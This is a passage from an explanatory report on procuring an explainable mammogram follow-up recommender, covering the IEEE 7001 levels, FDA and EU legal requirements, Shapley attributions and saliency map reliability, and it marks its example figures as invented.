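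The last gap concerns contrastive questions, which ask why the system chose one option rather than another. The doctor in the running case expected a return to annual mammograms, so what she wants to know is why ultrasound ranked above it. An answer to "why ultrasound?" may not tell her. Suppose, with invented figures, that the patient's age adds 0.10 to the score for ultrasound and 0.15 to the score for annual mammograms. An explanation of the ultrasound score alone would list her age as a reason for ultrasound. In the comparison between the two options, her age counts against it:

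0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05

Winikoff and colleagues also mention questions about what would have to change for the system to recommend something different. These questions are most useful to people who can act on the answer, such as loan applicants, and less useful to a patient when the answer is something she cannot change, such as her mother's medical history.

The scoresheet is unproven. When Winikoff and colleagues published it, only they had used it, and only on existing systems rather than on a specification for a new one. A hospital can still easily ask a developer the scoresheet's questions, and it would learn something useful if the developer could not explain how it checked faithfulness.

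A hospital that needs more detailed wording can use ISO/IEC's technical specification on explainability, which covers a system from inception to retirement. It describes people's explanation needs in terms of their expertise and the scope, completeness and depth of the information, and it distinguishes numeric, visual, textual, structured, example-based and interactive forms of explanation. IEEE's standard treats explainability as the part of transparency that non-experts can access, whereas ISO/IEC excludes transparency from explainability. A contract that draws on both documents should therefore define the term.

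### Designers' doubts about the standard

Schor and colleagues tested the scale on people who build algorithmic systems, including software engineers, product managers and interface designers. In late 2021 they surveyed 40 of them and interviewed 22 of the same group. Each interviewee considered one level, from 1 to 3, in one of two scenarios from the standard, credit scoring or online video moderation. Four thought the level was appropriate, eleven thought it was appropriate only under certain conditions, and seven rejected it.

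Over half of the interviewees thought the levels gave too little information for someone to implement them. One asked about level 3, "which granularity do you go for?" Another, who had been discussing level 1, imagined a malicious engineer who had several reasons for refusing a loan and displayed the most offensive one. Similarly, a careless developer could make the mammogram recommender display "age" beside every recommendation. Age might be a true reason, but it would rarely help a doctor.

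The IEEE standard deliberately gives no advice on how to design transparency into a system. That is defensible, but it leaves the buyer to decide what "brief" means, how many reasons to display and what terms to use.

Some of the other objections matter less in a clinic. One designer argued that an explanation after a moderation decision would often frustrate the video's creator, who could have used the information earlier. But a doctor reads the recommender's reasons before she orders a test, when she can still act on them. Only one interviewee gave healthcare as a field of work, and neither scenario involved a professional checking a system's advice. The study also asked designers what they thought of the levels but did not test whether the levels helped users.

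The survey suggests that hospitals will have to ask for explanations if they want them. Although 30 of 36 respondents agreed that designing for transparency was important, only 10 of 40 said they were likely to provide level 3, and only 14 said they were likely to provide level 4. The most common obstacle was lack of time, which 24 of the 40 mentioned, followed by a clash with other priorities. A hospital can change those priorities by making these levels of explanation a condition of purchase.

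### What clinicians need and have time for

General support for transparency in clinical AI is a weak guide to which explanations a doctor would use. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) describes a study whose panel included 11 health professionals, three medical students, four software developers and six patient, caregiver or parent partners. At the start, 25 of 29 respondents rated AI transparency as important or very important, although 13 had never encountered the idea before.

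The panel required a higher minimum level of transparency the more deeply the AI was involved, from informing a patient, through informing a clinician, triage and diagnosis, to treatment. Perceived risk, however, peaked at triage. A hospital that sets its transparency requirements by perceived risk alone might therefore require less for treatment software than the panel would accept. The mammogram recommender suggests further tests, which puts it somewhere between informing a clinician and diagnosis, and its advice can affect whether a doctor finds a cancer.

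*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* also argues against treating training in AI as a substitute for transparency built into the system, partly because automation bias can persist among people with that training. This counts against accepting a supplier's level 2 training material in place of the reasons required by level 3. Participants also accepted notices about data handling, a charter for governing AI and stronger external audits as solutions, though these are not explanations to users. These solutions reflected the study's round table on legal questions, so a different programme might have produced a different list.

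The explanations the panel said they would require may differ from those a doctor will read in a busy clinic. Suppose a doctor reviews 30 recommendations in a session. If each has a short list of reasons that takes 10 seconds to read, she spends five minutes on explanations. A two-minute interactive explanation for each would take an hour, and she would probably stop reading them. If she reads the short lists and asks a one-minute "what if?" question about the three recommendations that surprise her, she spends eight minutes in total. These figures are invented, but they are a reason to show a brief explanation every time and make the rest available on request. Too much information can also reduce trust. Schor and colleagues cite research by Kizilcec in which it did so for an algorithmic interface.

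Clinicians also need different explanations at different times. A doctor deciding whether to overrule an atypical diagnosis needs to know quickly why the system preferred it to her own. In another of ISO/IEC's examples, a doctor who has to tell a patient about a serious illness might explore the recommendation at more length before the appointment to prepare for the patient's questions.

### Levels for the mammogram recommender

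The recommender needs a level 1 explanation to supply the information that the FDA found lacking. A doctor can read this explanation before first using the software and return to it when a patient seems unusual. How much the explanation should reveal about the training data is a separate decision.

The case for level 2 is weaker because no study described here tested whether interactive training improves doctors' decisions about mammograms. However, the training takes no time during appointments, and the standard's medical diagnosis example includes level 2. A short exercise could include imaginary patients for whom the system's recommendation is wrong, so that doctors practise disagreeing with it.

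Level 3 is the most important for daily use because it helps the doctor catch mistakes like the one about the stepmother. Level 4 helps when a fact in the record is uncertain. If the patient cannot remember whether her mother was 44 or 54 at diagnosis, the doctor can ask whether the difference would change the ranking. If it would not, the doctor does not need to spend time finding out.

The hospital can leave out level 5. The decision about follow-up is not urgent, so the doctor has time to ask for more explanation when she wants it, and a display that keeps changing would distract her from the patient. Most of the designers surveyed also expected level 5 to be difficult to provide. The hospital should record these reasons and reconsider them if it later buys software for more urgent decisions.

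The first line of the specification is therefore:

> The recommender shall provide IEEE 7001 user levels 1 to 4 to the clinicians who decide on follow-up after a mammogram. It shall display the level 3 explanation with every recommendation and answer level 4 questions, including why it ranked one option above another. The developer shall state how it checked that these explanations are faithful, and shall state when they are uncertain or do not apply. The hospital does not require level 5.

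## Finding the legal minimum in the United States and Europe

A hospital's specification can exceed the legal minimum. In the United States, that minimum depends mainly on whether the recommender is a medical device. In the European Union, it comes from the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), whose rules for medical devices start to apply in August 2028, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies. Developers are free to depart from some of the most detailed guidance, so a hospital also needs to know which requirements are binding.

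### The US exemption for decision support

US law treats software intended for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some decision support for health professionals. The FDA's guidance of 29 January 2026 sets out how the agency interprets the exemption. Software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
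2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a diagnosis, a test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

The criteria are binding because Congress wrote them into statute, but developers don't have to follow the FDA's interpretation and can use another approach that satisfies the statute. The agency uses "should" for recommendations, not requirements.

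The mammogram recommender meets the first three criteria. It uses the radiologist's report, not the image, and the FDA counts a written finding, such as a BI-RADS category, as medical information. It gives doctors a list of options without directing them to choose a particular one. Software that gives a single instruction would fail Criterion 3, although the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Software that makes recommendations to patients or carers does not qualify for the exemption.

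### What Criterion 4 asks a developer to disclose

The statute does not list what a professional needs to review a recommendation, so the FDA recommends specific disclosures. The table summarises them, with invented examples for the mammogram recommender.

| Subject | What the FDA recommends disclosing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The intended use, clinicians and patients | "For doctors choosing non-urgent follow-up after an annual mammogram" |
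| Inputs | The medical information required, why it is relevant, how to obtain it and how good it must be | "Breast density, taken from a report less than 15 months old" |
| Method | The general approach, such as an expert panel, a statistical model or machine learning | "A neural network that estimates which follow-up test is most likely to find a cancer" |
| Data | Enough detail for clinicians to judge whether the data represent their own patients and whether the developer followed good practice | The number of cases by site, breast density and ethnic group |
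| Validation | The results of clinical studies, including groups in which performance is untested or varies widely | "We had too few women under 45 to estimate performance" |
| The individual patient | Relevant facts about her, and any missing, corrupted or unexpected data | "Mother's age at diagnosis is missing" |

A developer can write most of this once, in the software or its labelling, but the information about the individual patient has to come with each recommendation. The FDA says clinicians will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's record to the criteria in a guideline.

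The FDA recommends plain-language information even when the software is complex or proprietary. It also warns against overloading clinicians, and suggests prioritizing the information most relevant to the decision and making further detail available. Some developers may need to run usability tests, for example to check whether doctors notice that the mother's age is missing.

Two of the FDA's examples show how much can depend on disclosure. Both products, one for cancer and one for depression, rank treatments by analysing outcomes reported in a database of clinical studies. The cancer product is exempt. It gives doctors the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The depression product is a device because it provides neither the full reports nor the best-matching studies.

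A neural network has no equivalent of those reports, since its recommendations come from weights fitted to thousands of cases. The FDA does not rule out neural networks under Criterion 4, though one could argue that none can meet it because a doctor can never review the real basis for a network's output. The agency includes machine learning among the methods a developer can summarise, and its objections to the mammogram recommender concern missing information, not the type of algorithm.

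But the FDA does not promise that supplying the information would be enough. It gives three detailed examples of software that satisfies Criterion 4 but describes none of them as a neural network. The first two rely on practice guidelines and published studies, while the third, for lung disease, compares the patient with similar people in a database. The developer of a neural network therefore has less certainty about what the agency would accept. If a developer claims the exemption, a hospital should ask how it concluded that its software qualifies.

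### Software that cannot use the exemption

Software that analyses a mammogram image is a device however well it explains its findings, because it fails Criterion 1 and an explanation can help only with Criterion 4. The mammogram recommender would therefore lose its exemption if the developer updated it to read the image itself. Criterion 1 also rules out some data that clinicians might not think of as images or signals. Exempt software can use a single blood glucose result or a BRCA1 result from the medical record, but the FDA treats frequent readings from a continuous glucose monitor, or a file of genetic variants from a sequencing machine, as a pattern.

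The FDA excludes time-critical software based on its interpretation of the statute, not the statute's wording. It reasons that a clinician who must act urgently is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that automation bias increases under time pressure. In one of its examples, software uses a radiologist's written findings, as the mammogram recommender does, to indicate whether a patient with a suspected stroke should go to a major stroke centre. The FDA considers this software a device because the decision is urgent.

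The time frame of a prediction can by itself change how the FDA treats software. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules for a product that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would if the same product predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

A doctor with two minutes to decide in an emergency cannot check the training data or read a validation study. Although regulating the software as a device may seem to penalise developers who provide quick, clear explanations that doctors could use in emergencies, it makes someone else responsible for checking the software beforehand.

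### The three omissions in the mammogram example

The FDA classifies the mammogram recommender as a device only because it fails Criterion 4, which requires software to let doctors independently review the basis for its recommendations. Three omissions prevent them from doing so.

The developer has not adequately disclosed the inputs. A doctor cannot tell which parts of the medical record or the radiologist's report the software uses, so she does not know whether it took the mother's cancer into account. A published list of inputs would show her what information the software can use, but she would also need to see the values it used for this patient to catch the error about the stepmother.

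The developer also gives too little detail about its data. Doctors cannot see how the 100,000 cases are divided among the ten sites, so one site could have supplied 91,000 of them and the other nine only 1,000 each. Doctors also cannot see whether the development and validation datasets were independent. If some women's records were in both, the software could appear more accurate than it would be for new patients.

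Finally, the software does not identify the key variables that influenced its recommendation. The FDA does not prescribe a method for identifying these variables or a test of faithfulness. However, a list of plausible reasons would not be enough, because the variables listed must have affected the ranking.

Levels 1 and 3, which the specification already requires, could supply what is missing. The FDA does not ask for interactive training or answers to "what if?" questions, so levels 2 and 4 go beyond its recommendations.

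### What follows if the software is a device

A recommender that fails Criterion 4 can still be sold if its developer complies with the rules for medical devices, which can require FDA clearance or approval before sale, depending on the product's risks. A hospital could then buy it even if none of its recommendations came with a reason.

Adding good explanations to a product may take it outside the device rules, in which case the FDA may not have reviewed its performance. A hospital should therefore examine the validation evidence for an exempt product especially carefully. It also should not assume that a device's explanations are useful or faithful because the FDA cleared the device.

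The binding transparency requirements for devices are mainly general labelling rules, such as the requirement for adequate directions for use. The FDA's specific advice on AI is not binding. In June 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published guiding principles on transparency for machine-learning devices. The principles cover informing users about a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. "When available" allows for devices that cannot explain individual outputs.

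In January 2025, the FDA published more detailed draft guidance on AI devices. It recommended that labelling describe the model's inputs and outputs, the data used to develop and test it, its performance and its known limitations. It also suggested a short summary called a model card. A hospital can ask for the same information in its contract, using the final guidance if the FDA has issued it.

### The end of the federal source-attribute rule

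Until 28 December 2026, a separate US rule requires background information about some predictive software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, applies the rule through its certification programme for health-record systems. Almost every hospital uses a certified system, partly because Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, links some payments to using one.

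The rule, known as HTI-1, calls this information source attributes. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the tool's developer and funding source, its output, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of its training and test data. Developers had until the end of 2024 to make source attributes available to users in plain language, on the screen or through a link.

According to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the rule's broad definition of predictive decision support covers technology that derives relationships from training data and then produces a prediction, classification or recommendation, among other outputs. The mammogram recommender fits this definition. But the duty falls on developers of certified systems who choose to include such tools in them, not on an independent company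 that sells a recommender directly to a hospital.

In December 2025, the government proposed removing the source-attribute requirements. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), ONC published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026, effective 28 December. The rule removes the requirements to support source attributes and to let users access and modify them, along with the requirement for developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

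ONC's stated reason is that, according to developers, most clinical users engaged little with the information. This is plausible, since a doctor is unlikely to open a description of the training data while seeing a patient. But low use by doctors is a poor reason to withhold the information from the committee that decides whether to buy the tool. The developers also save money if the requirement ends. Their reports are better evidence for showing doctors a short explanation on the screen than for dropping the background information.

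Hospitals and clinicians objected that the change would leave them to vet AI products without standardised disclosures (Legal 500, *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched*, 2026). ONC may return to the subject in its next set of rules, but it is unclear whether it will propose new transparency requirements.

Until then, hospitals will have to rely on contracts. Developers can keep a function in their products after its certification requirement is removed, so many may still have the information. However, Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports warnings that developers could sell removed functions as optional or premium features. A hospital that wants source attributes after December should request them explicitly and agree on the price before signing a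 contract.

### Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act

European device law has no equivalent of the Criterion 4 exemption, so a developer cannot take its recommender outside the rules by explaining it better. The AI Act adds requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, or because it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by the laws in Annex I. These include the EU's regulation on medical devices, and a medical device with AI is high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before sale. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs this assessment, so the mammogram recommender would probably be high-risk.

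Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must supply clear instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for particular groups of people and relevant information about the training, validation and test data.

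Article 13 does not clearly require a reason for each recommendation. The instructions must describe the system's technical ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable". A developer could argue that a ranked list with good documentation is transparent enough. A hospital could reply that a doctor cannot interpret an unexpected ranking without knowing what produced it. The hospital's reading fits the article's purpose better, but the wording is unclear enough that a contract should settle the point.

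Article 14 strengthens the hospital's argument. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output, but only as far as is appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances. An override button alone is unlikely to be enough, given how often wrong suggestions misled the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment.

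Both articles mainly place duties on the developer, but Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The hospital would struggle to do this if it bought a recommender whose output its doctors could not interpret.

### Patients' right to an explanation under Article 86

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on the output of a high-risk system. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

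The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III. The mammogram recommender is high-risk because of Annex I, so its patients could not use that right. The gap is surprising because the article refers to harm to health.

Annex III covers some healthcare software, including systems for triaging emergency patients and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services. If such a system found a woman ineligible for an MRI, she could therefore invoke Article 86. Her right to do so would be less clear if the software had only placed her low on a waiting list, because that affects when she receives the scan, not whether she is eligible for it.

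### New dates and an unsettled status for medical devices

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk requirements. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026), which describes the political agreement behind the regulation, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, including medical devices.

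A recommender bought before August 2028 may remain exempt from the requirements after that date. The AI Act generally does not apply to high-risk systems already on the market when the relevant rules take effect, unless the developer later changes their design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. A hospital that expects to use a recommender for several years can still require compliance with Articles 13 and 14 in its contract.

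In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a revision of the medical device rules that would also move devices from Section A to Section B of Annex I to the AI Act. The main part of the Act, including Articles 13 and 14, would then no longer apply to devices directly, but the EU could write similar requirements into the device rules.

Supporters of the move want developers to follow one set of rules instead of two that overlap. The European Parliament backed it by a large majority on 26 March 2026, according to Medical Device Network. But in the Omnibus negotiations, the Council, which represents national governments, insisted on keeping both sets of requirements and prevailed, as the industry association MedTech Europe reported with regret in its *AI Digital Health Newsletter*. Mondaq describes the compromise as a limited mechanism that allows the Commission to reduce AI Act requirements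 where the device rules already impose similar ones.

The dispute has continued in negotiations over the device rules. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), a press release from late September, the German association of testing organisations TÜV-Verband warned against using the reform to remove medical devices from the AI Act. Some of its members assess devices, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome, as manufacturers do. The proposal was not yet law at that point. Unless the EU adopts it, a hospital should plan for Articles 13 and 14 to apply from August 2028.

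### The GDPR and the meaning of "meaningful information"

The GDPR has applied since May 2018. It gives rights to the person whose data an organisation uses, in this case the patient rather than the doctor. Its wider rules on health data matter more for the people whose records trained the system.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. If such a decision uses health data, the organisation needs the person's explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest. Article 15 entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic involved and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

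These rights usually won't apply to the mammogram recommender, because a doctor decides on the follow-up. However, they may still apply if the doctor's approval is only a formality. In a December 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score could be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. If doctors ordered whichever test ranked first without looking at the patient's record, the patient could argue that the software had made the decision. It is uncertain whether a court would extend the judgment to a ranked list of medical options. A hospital can reduce the risk by giving doctors the time and information to disagree with the software, and by recording how often they do.

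When Article 15 does apply, the same court's 2025 ruling in case C-203/22 explains what the patient is owed. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer not creditworthy enough. The customer asked how the assessment worked, and Dun & Bradstreet withheld information, citing trade secrecy.

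The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise, intelligible and easily accessible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would suffice. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

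That suggestion closely resembles the level 4 explanation in the IEEE standard. The words "actually applied" exclude a plausible reason that played no part in the result, so the ruling supports requiring faithful explanations, though it does not specify how to test them.

Trade secrecy does not automatically defeat the request. If the organisation believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's protected data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests. National law cannot exclude the right of access as a general rule when a trade secret is at stake. A hospital would need the developer's help to comply, so it should secure that help before a patient asks.

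### Who is owed what

The table sets out the main duties. Only a contract can make the non-binding recommendations enforceable against a developer.

| Who is owed an explanation | What they are owed | By whom | From when | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US clinicians using exempt software | The means to review the basis for recommendations independently | The developer, if it wants the exemption | December 2016; current guidance from January 2026 | Criterion 4 is binding as a condition of exemption. The detailed list of disclosures is guidance. |
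| US clinicians using a regulated device | Adequate labelling; information on the AI's data, performance and limitations | The developer | Now | General labelling rules are binding. The advice specific to AI is guidance. |
| US users of predictive tools in certified health-record systems | Source attributes in plain language | The developer of the certified system | End of 2024 to 28 December 2026 | Binding until removal |
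| EU hospitals using a high-risk medical device | Instructions and enough transparency to interpret the output (Article 13) | The developer | 2 August 2028 | Binding, unless the EU changes the status of devices |
| EU clinicians overseeing such a device | A design that lets them understand, question and override it (Article 14) | The developer | 2 August 2028 | Binding, with the same uncertainty |
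| EU patients affected by an Annex III system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision (Article 86) | The organisation that made the decision | High-risk rules for Annex III apply from 2 December 2027 | Binding, but does not cover the mammogram recommender |
| EU patients subject to a solely automated decision | Meaningful information about the logic involved (GDPR Article 15) | The organisation responsible for the data processing | May 2018; interpreted by the court in February 2025 | Binding |

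### The legal line for the mammogram recommender

A US hospital could lawfully buy the recommender with its three omissions if the developer complied with the device rules, but the hospital's doctors would be unable to review the recommendations. The FDA's Criterion 4 disclosures are a better minimum for the contract, whether or not the developer wants the exemption. A European hospital can use them too, because they are more specific than Article 13 about what doctors should receive with each recommendation.

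The second line of the specification is therefore:

> The developer shall state whether the recommender is a regulated medical device in each jurisdiction where the hospital uses it, and shall provide evidence of any authorisation or the grounds for any exemption. Whether or not the recommender is regulated, the developer shall give clinicians the information that the FDA recommends under Criterion 4, including all inputs, the make-up and independence of the development and validation data, and the key variables behind each recommendation. For use in the European Union, the developer shall meet Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act by 2 August 2028, even if the law exempts products already on the market, and shall help the hospital answer patients' requests under Article 15 of the GDPR. The developer shall not withhold this information solely because it is proprietary.

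## Specifying the brief explanation shown with each recommendation

The level 3 explanation has to fit into the ten seconds or so that a doctor can spare, which is enough time to read about 40 words. For the 47-year-old patient, the screen might show the following, with invented figures:

> Ultrasound ranks first and annual mammograms second. The main reasons, compared with a 60-year-old who has non-dense tissue and no family history, are the patient's dense tissue and her mother's breast cancer at 44. Confidence is 60%. BRCA1 status is missing.

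If the patient is unlike the women in the validation study, and only then, the display would add a line such as "Too few women under 45 in our tests". Each line comes from a different calculation and can be wrong while the others are right, so the hospital has to specify and test each one separately. Longer explanations can wait until the doctor asks for them. Only trials can establish whether the display improves her decisions.

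### Dividing the score among the inputs

The simplest way to find the main reasons is to change one input at a time, as in the earlier example where removing the mother's cancer lowered the score for ultrasound from 0.70 to 0.45. Suppose the network gives a score of 0.20, which is 0.50 lower than the patient's, to a comparison woman who is 60 and has non-dense tissue and no family history but is otherwise identical. Changing the patient's tissue to non-dense lowers her score by 0.35, and changing her age to 60 lowers it by 0.08. With the 0.25 for her mother's cancer, these effects add up to 0.68. This exceeds the 0.50 difference because dense tissue and family history reinforce each other in this network, and the method counts their joint effect twice.

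Shapley values avoid the double counting. They come from game theory, where they divide a shared cost among the people who incurred it, and Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe how the same formula divides a model's score among its inputs. The share of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of the other inputs, including the empty group. Here n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the patient's values and the rest have the comparison woman's. A number followed by an exclamation mark is multiplied by every smaller whole number down to 1, so 3! is 6, and 0! counts as 1. The second bracket is the amount that input i adds to the score when it joins S. The first bracket weights this amount by the share of all possible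 orders of adding the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Three inputs give eight versions of the record, and the network scores each one (invented figures):

| Values taken from the patient | Score for ultrasound |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Dense tissue | 0.40 |
| Mother's cancer | 0.30 |
| Age 47 | 0.25 |
| Dense tissue and mother's cancer | 0.62 |
| Dense tissue and age 47 | 0.45 |
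| Mother's cancer and age 47 | 0.35 |
| All three | 0.70 |

The weight is 1/3 when the group is empty, 1/6 when it contains one input, and 1/3 when it contains two. The shares are therefore:

Dense tissue: ⅓(0.40 − 0.20) + ⅙(0.62 − 0.30) + ⅙(0.45 − 0.25) + ⅓(0.70 − 0.35) = 0.27

Mother's cancer: ⅓(0.30 − 0.20) + ⅙(0.62 − 0.40) + ⅙(0.35 − 0.25) + ⅓(0.70 − 0.45) = 0.17

Age 47: ⅓(0.25 − 0.20) + ⅙(0.45 − 0.40) + ⅙(0.35 − 0.30) + ⅓(0.70 − 0.62) = 0.06

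They add up to 0.50, the whole difference between the two women. The screen can leave out the numbers and list the two largest reasons in order.

The shares describe the network rather than the patient's body. A share of 0.17 for the mother's cancer does not mean that the cancer raises the daughter's risk by 17 percentage points, or that the network weights it correctly.

### The choice of comparison patient

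The comparison woman is called the baseline, and a different one would give different reasons. Suppose the developer had chosen a 47-year-old with dense tissue and no family history. The table puts her score at 0.45. The patient matches her on tissue and age, so those inputs get nothing, and the mother's cancer gets the entire remaining difference:

0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25

Dense tissue was the main reason and is now not a reason at all, although the network, the patient and the recommendation are the same. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes the same effect when the baseline is the average patient, using an example in which height and weight receive zero attribution because the person's values happen to be average.

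Both answers are correct. The first explains why this patient differs from a typical older woman, and the second why she differs from other women her age with dense breasts. But a doctor who doesn't know which comparison the software made could conclude that density was irrelevant. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, so the developer cannot avoid choosing a baseline by using zeros or averages. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that these results are meaningful only relative to such choices, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. The baseline is the most important item for a brief display, so the example names it in the second line.

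The baseline also has to be a plausible patient. If the software "removes" a patient's age by setting it to zero, the network scores a newborn with a mammogram report. The training data contained no such cases, so the score gives the doctor no useful information.

### Inputs that share or swap credit

Many facts in a medical record nearly duplicate each other. The recommender might receive breast density twice, once as a coded category and once as the phrase "dense tissue" in the radiologist's text.

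How much credit each input gets depends on how the method handles missing inputs. One version of the Shapley calculation infers a missing input from the remaining ones. If the category is missing but the phrase is there, it infers that the tissue is dense. With the figures above, this version gives about 0.12 to each of the two density entries and 0.19 to the mother's cancer. Family history moves to the top of the list because the credit for density is split between two entries.

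The split would be the same if the network read only one of the two entries and ignored the other. Sundararajan and Najmi demonstrate the problem on data from 442 diabetes patients. Their model used three of ten inputs, but this version of the explanation method also credited the other seven. A doctor could therefore see a reason on the screen that had no effect on the output.

The version in the worked calculation, which takes missing values from a fixed baseline, gives no credit to an input the network doesn't use. But it creates records in which the category is "dense" and the text contradicts it. Credit can also move between the two entries when the developer retrains the network, because the new network may rely on the phrase where the old one relied on the category. The doctor would then see a different reason for the same recommendation.

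A hospital can avoid most of this by requiring the developer to group inputs that carry the same information and treat each group as one reason. The two density entries would then change together and receive a combined 0.27. Grouping needs clinical judgement. For example, family history and BRCA1 status are related, but a doctor would want to see them separately.

### Repeated runs that disagree

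Calculating Shapley values exactly for n inputs requires 2ⁿ versions of the record, which is impossible for a network with 500 inputs, so software estimates the values from a sample of them. SHAP, the best-known family of estimation methods, usually also replaces the single baseline with a random sample of past patients and averages over them. Because of this sampling, two runs on the same patient can give different reasons.

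Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how often the leading input changes by running the same explanation five times with 100 background records each. For one kind of neural network on a large credit dataset, the leading input differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. On a small diabetes dataset, it stayed the same in about 96% to 97% of runs, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the data. A confident prediction did not guarantee a stable explanation. The instability was also easy to miss because the order of the inputs, which is what a doctor reads, changed while their numerical shares barely moved.

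A stable explanation can still be a poor one. Hwang and colleagues found that runs agreed much better when the background records were summarised as a few typical cases. But on the credit data, the three leading inputs then differed from those obtained with the full background by more than the researchers' threshold in 78% to 90% of comparisons. A developer could also make the runs agree perfectly by fixing the random numbers, but the explanation would still be arbitrary.

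Grouping the inputs helps here too. Ten clinical groups have only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. Running the hypothetical network with 1,500,000 weights on all of them takes about 1.5 billion multiplications, which a modern computer can do in about a second. With a fixed baseline, no sampling is needed, so the result is exact.

### Heat maps for software that reads images

If the developer extended the recommender to read the mammogram itself, the usual brief explanation would be a saliency map, a heat map of the parts of the image that most influenced the output. Three methods are common:

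- Occlusion blurs one small patch at a time and records how far the score falls.
- Integrated Gradients starts from a black image, brightens it step by step into the real one, and adds up each pixel's effect on the score along the way.
- Grad-CAM uses the network's last image-processing layer, which produces a stack of coarse grids, each recording where some learned pattern occurs. It weights each grid by how strongly the score responds to it, adds the grids together and stretches the result over the image.

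Early users judged the maps by eye, but *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that a map can look convincing without reflecting what the network has learned. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change when the learning is gone. Grad-CAM maps did change, but those from a method called Guided Backpropagation stayed almost the same. In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels, which left no real relationship to learn, and some maps still highlighted plausible parts of the image. The outlines looked convincing because they came from the image, and an edge detector, which uses no network, produced similar pictures.

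Later work made the test look less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes when each image contains several objects and only one determines the answer.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared saliency maps from seven methods with radiologists' judgement on ten chest X-ray findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and a separate group of radiologists marked the same images to provide a human benchmark. Grad-CAM generally performed best, but its hottest point fell inside the outline 29% less often than the radiologists' chosen point did, and 66% less often for lung lesions. It did worst on findings that were small or had complex shapes, which is discouraging for breast imaging, where a cancer may appear only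 as a cluster of tiny calcium specks. The study could not determine whether a miss was due to the map or to the network relying on the wrong part of the image.

### What heat maps can do now

More practically, studies from 2026 test whether a map can warn a doctor that a particular output is wrong. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from one US centre and tested them on X-rays from that centre, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Both networks' Grad-CAM maps passed the random-weights test, but the hottest point on the better network's maps fell inside the finding in 57.5% of cases, compared with 88.8% for radiologists.

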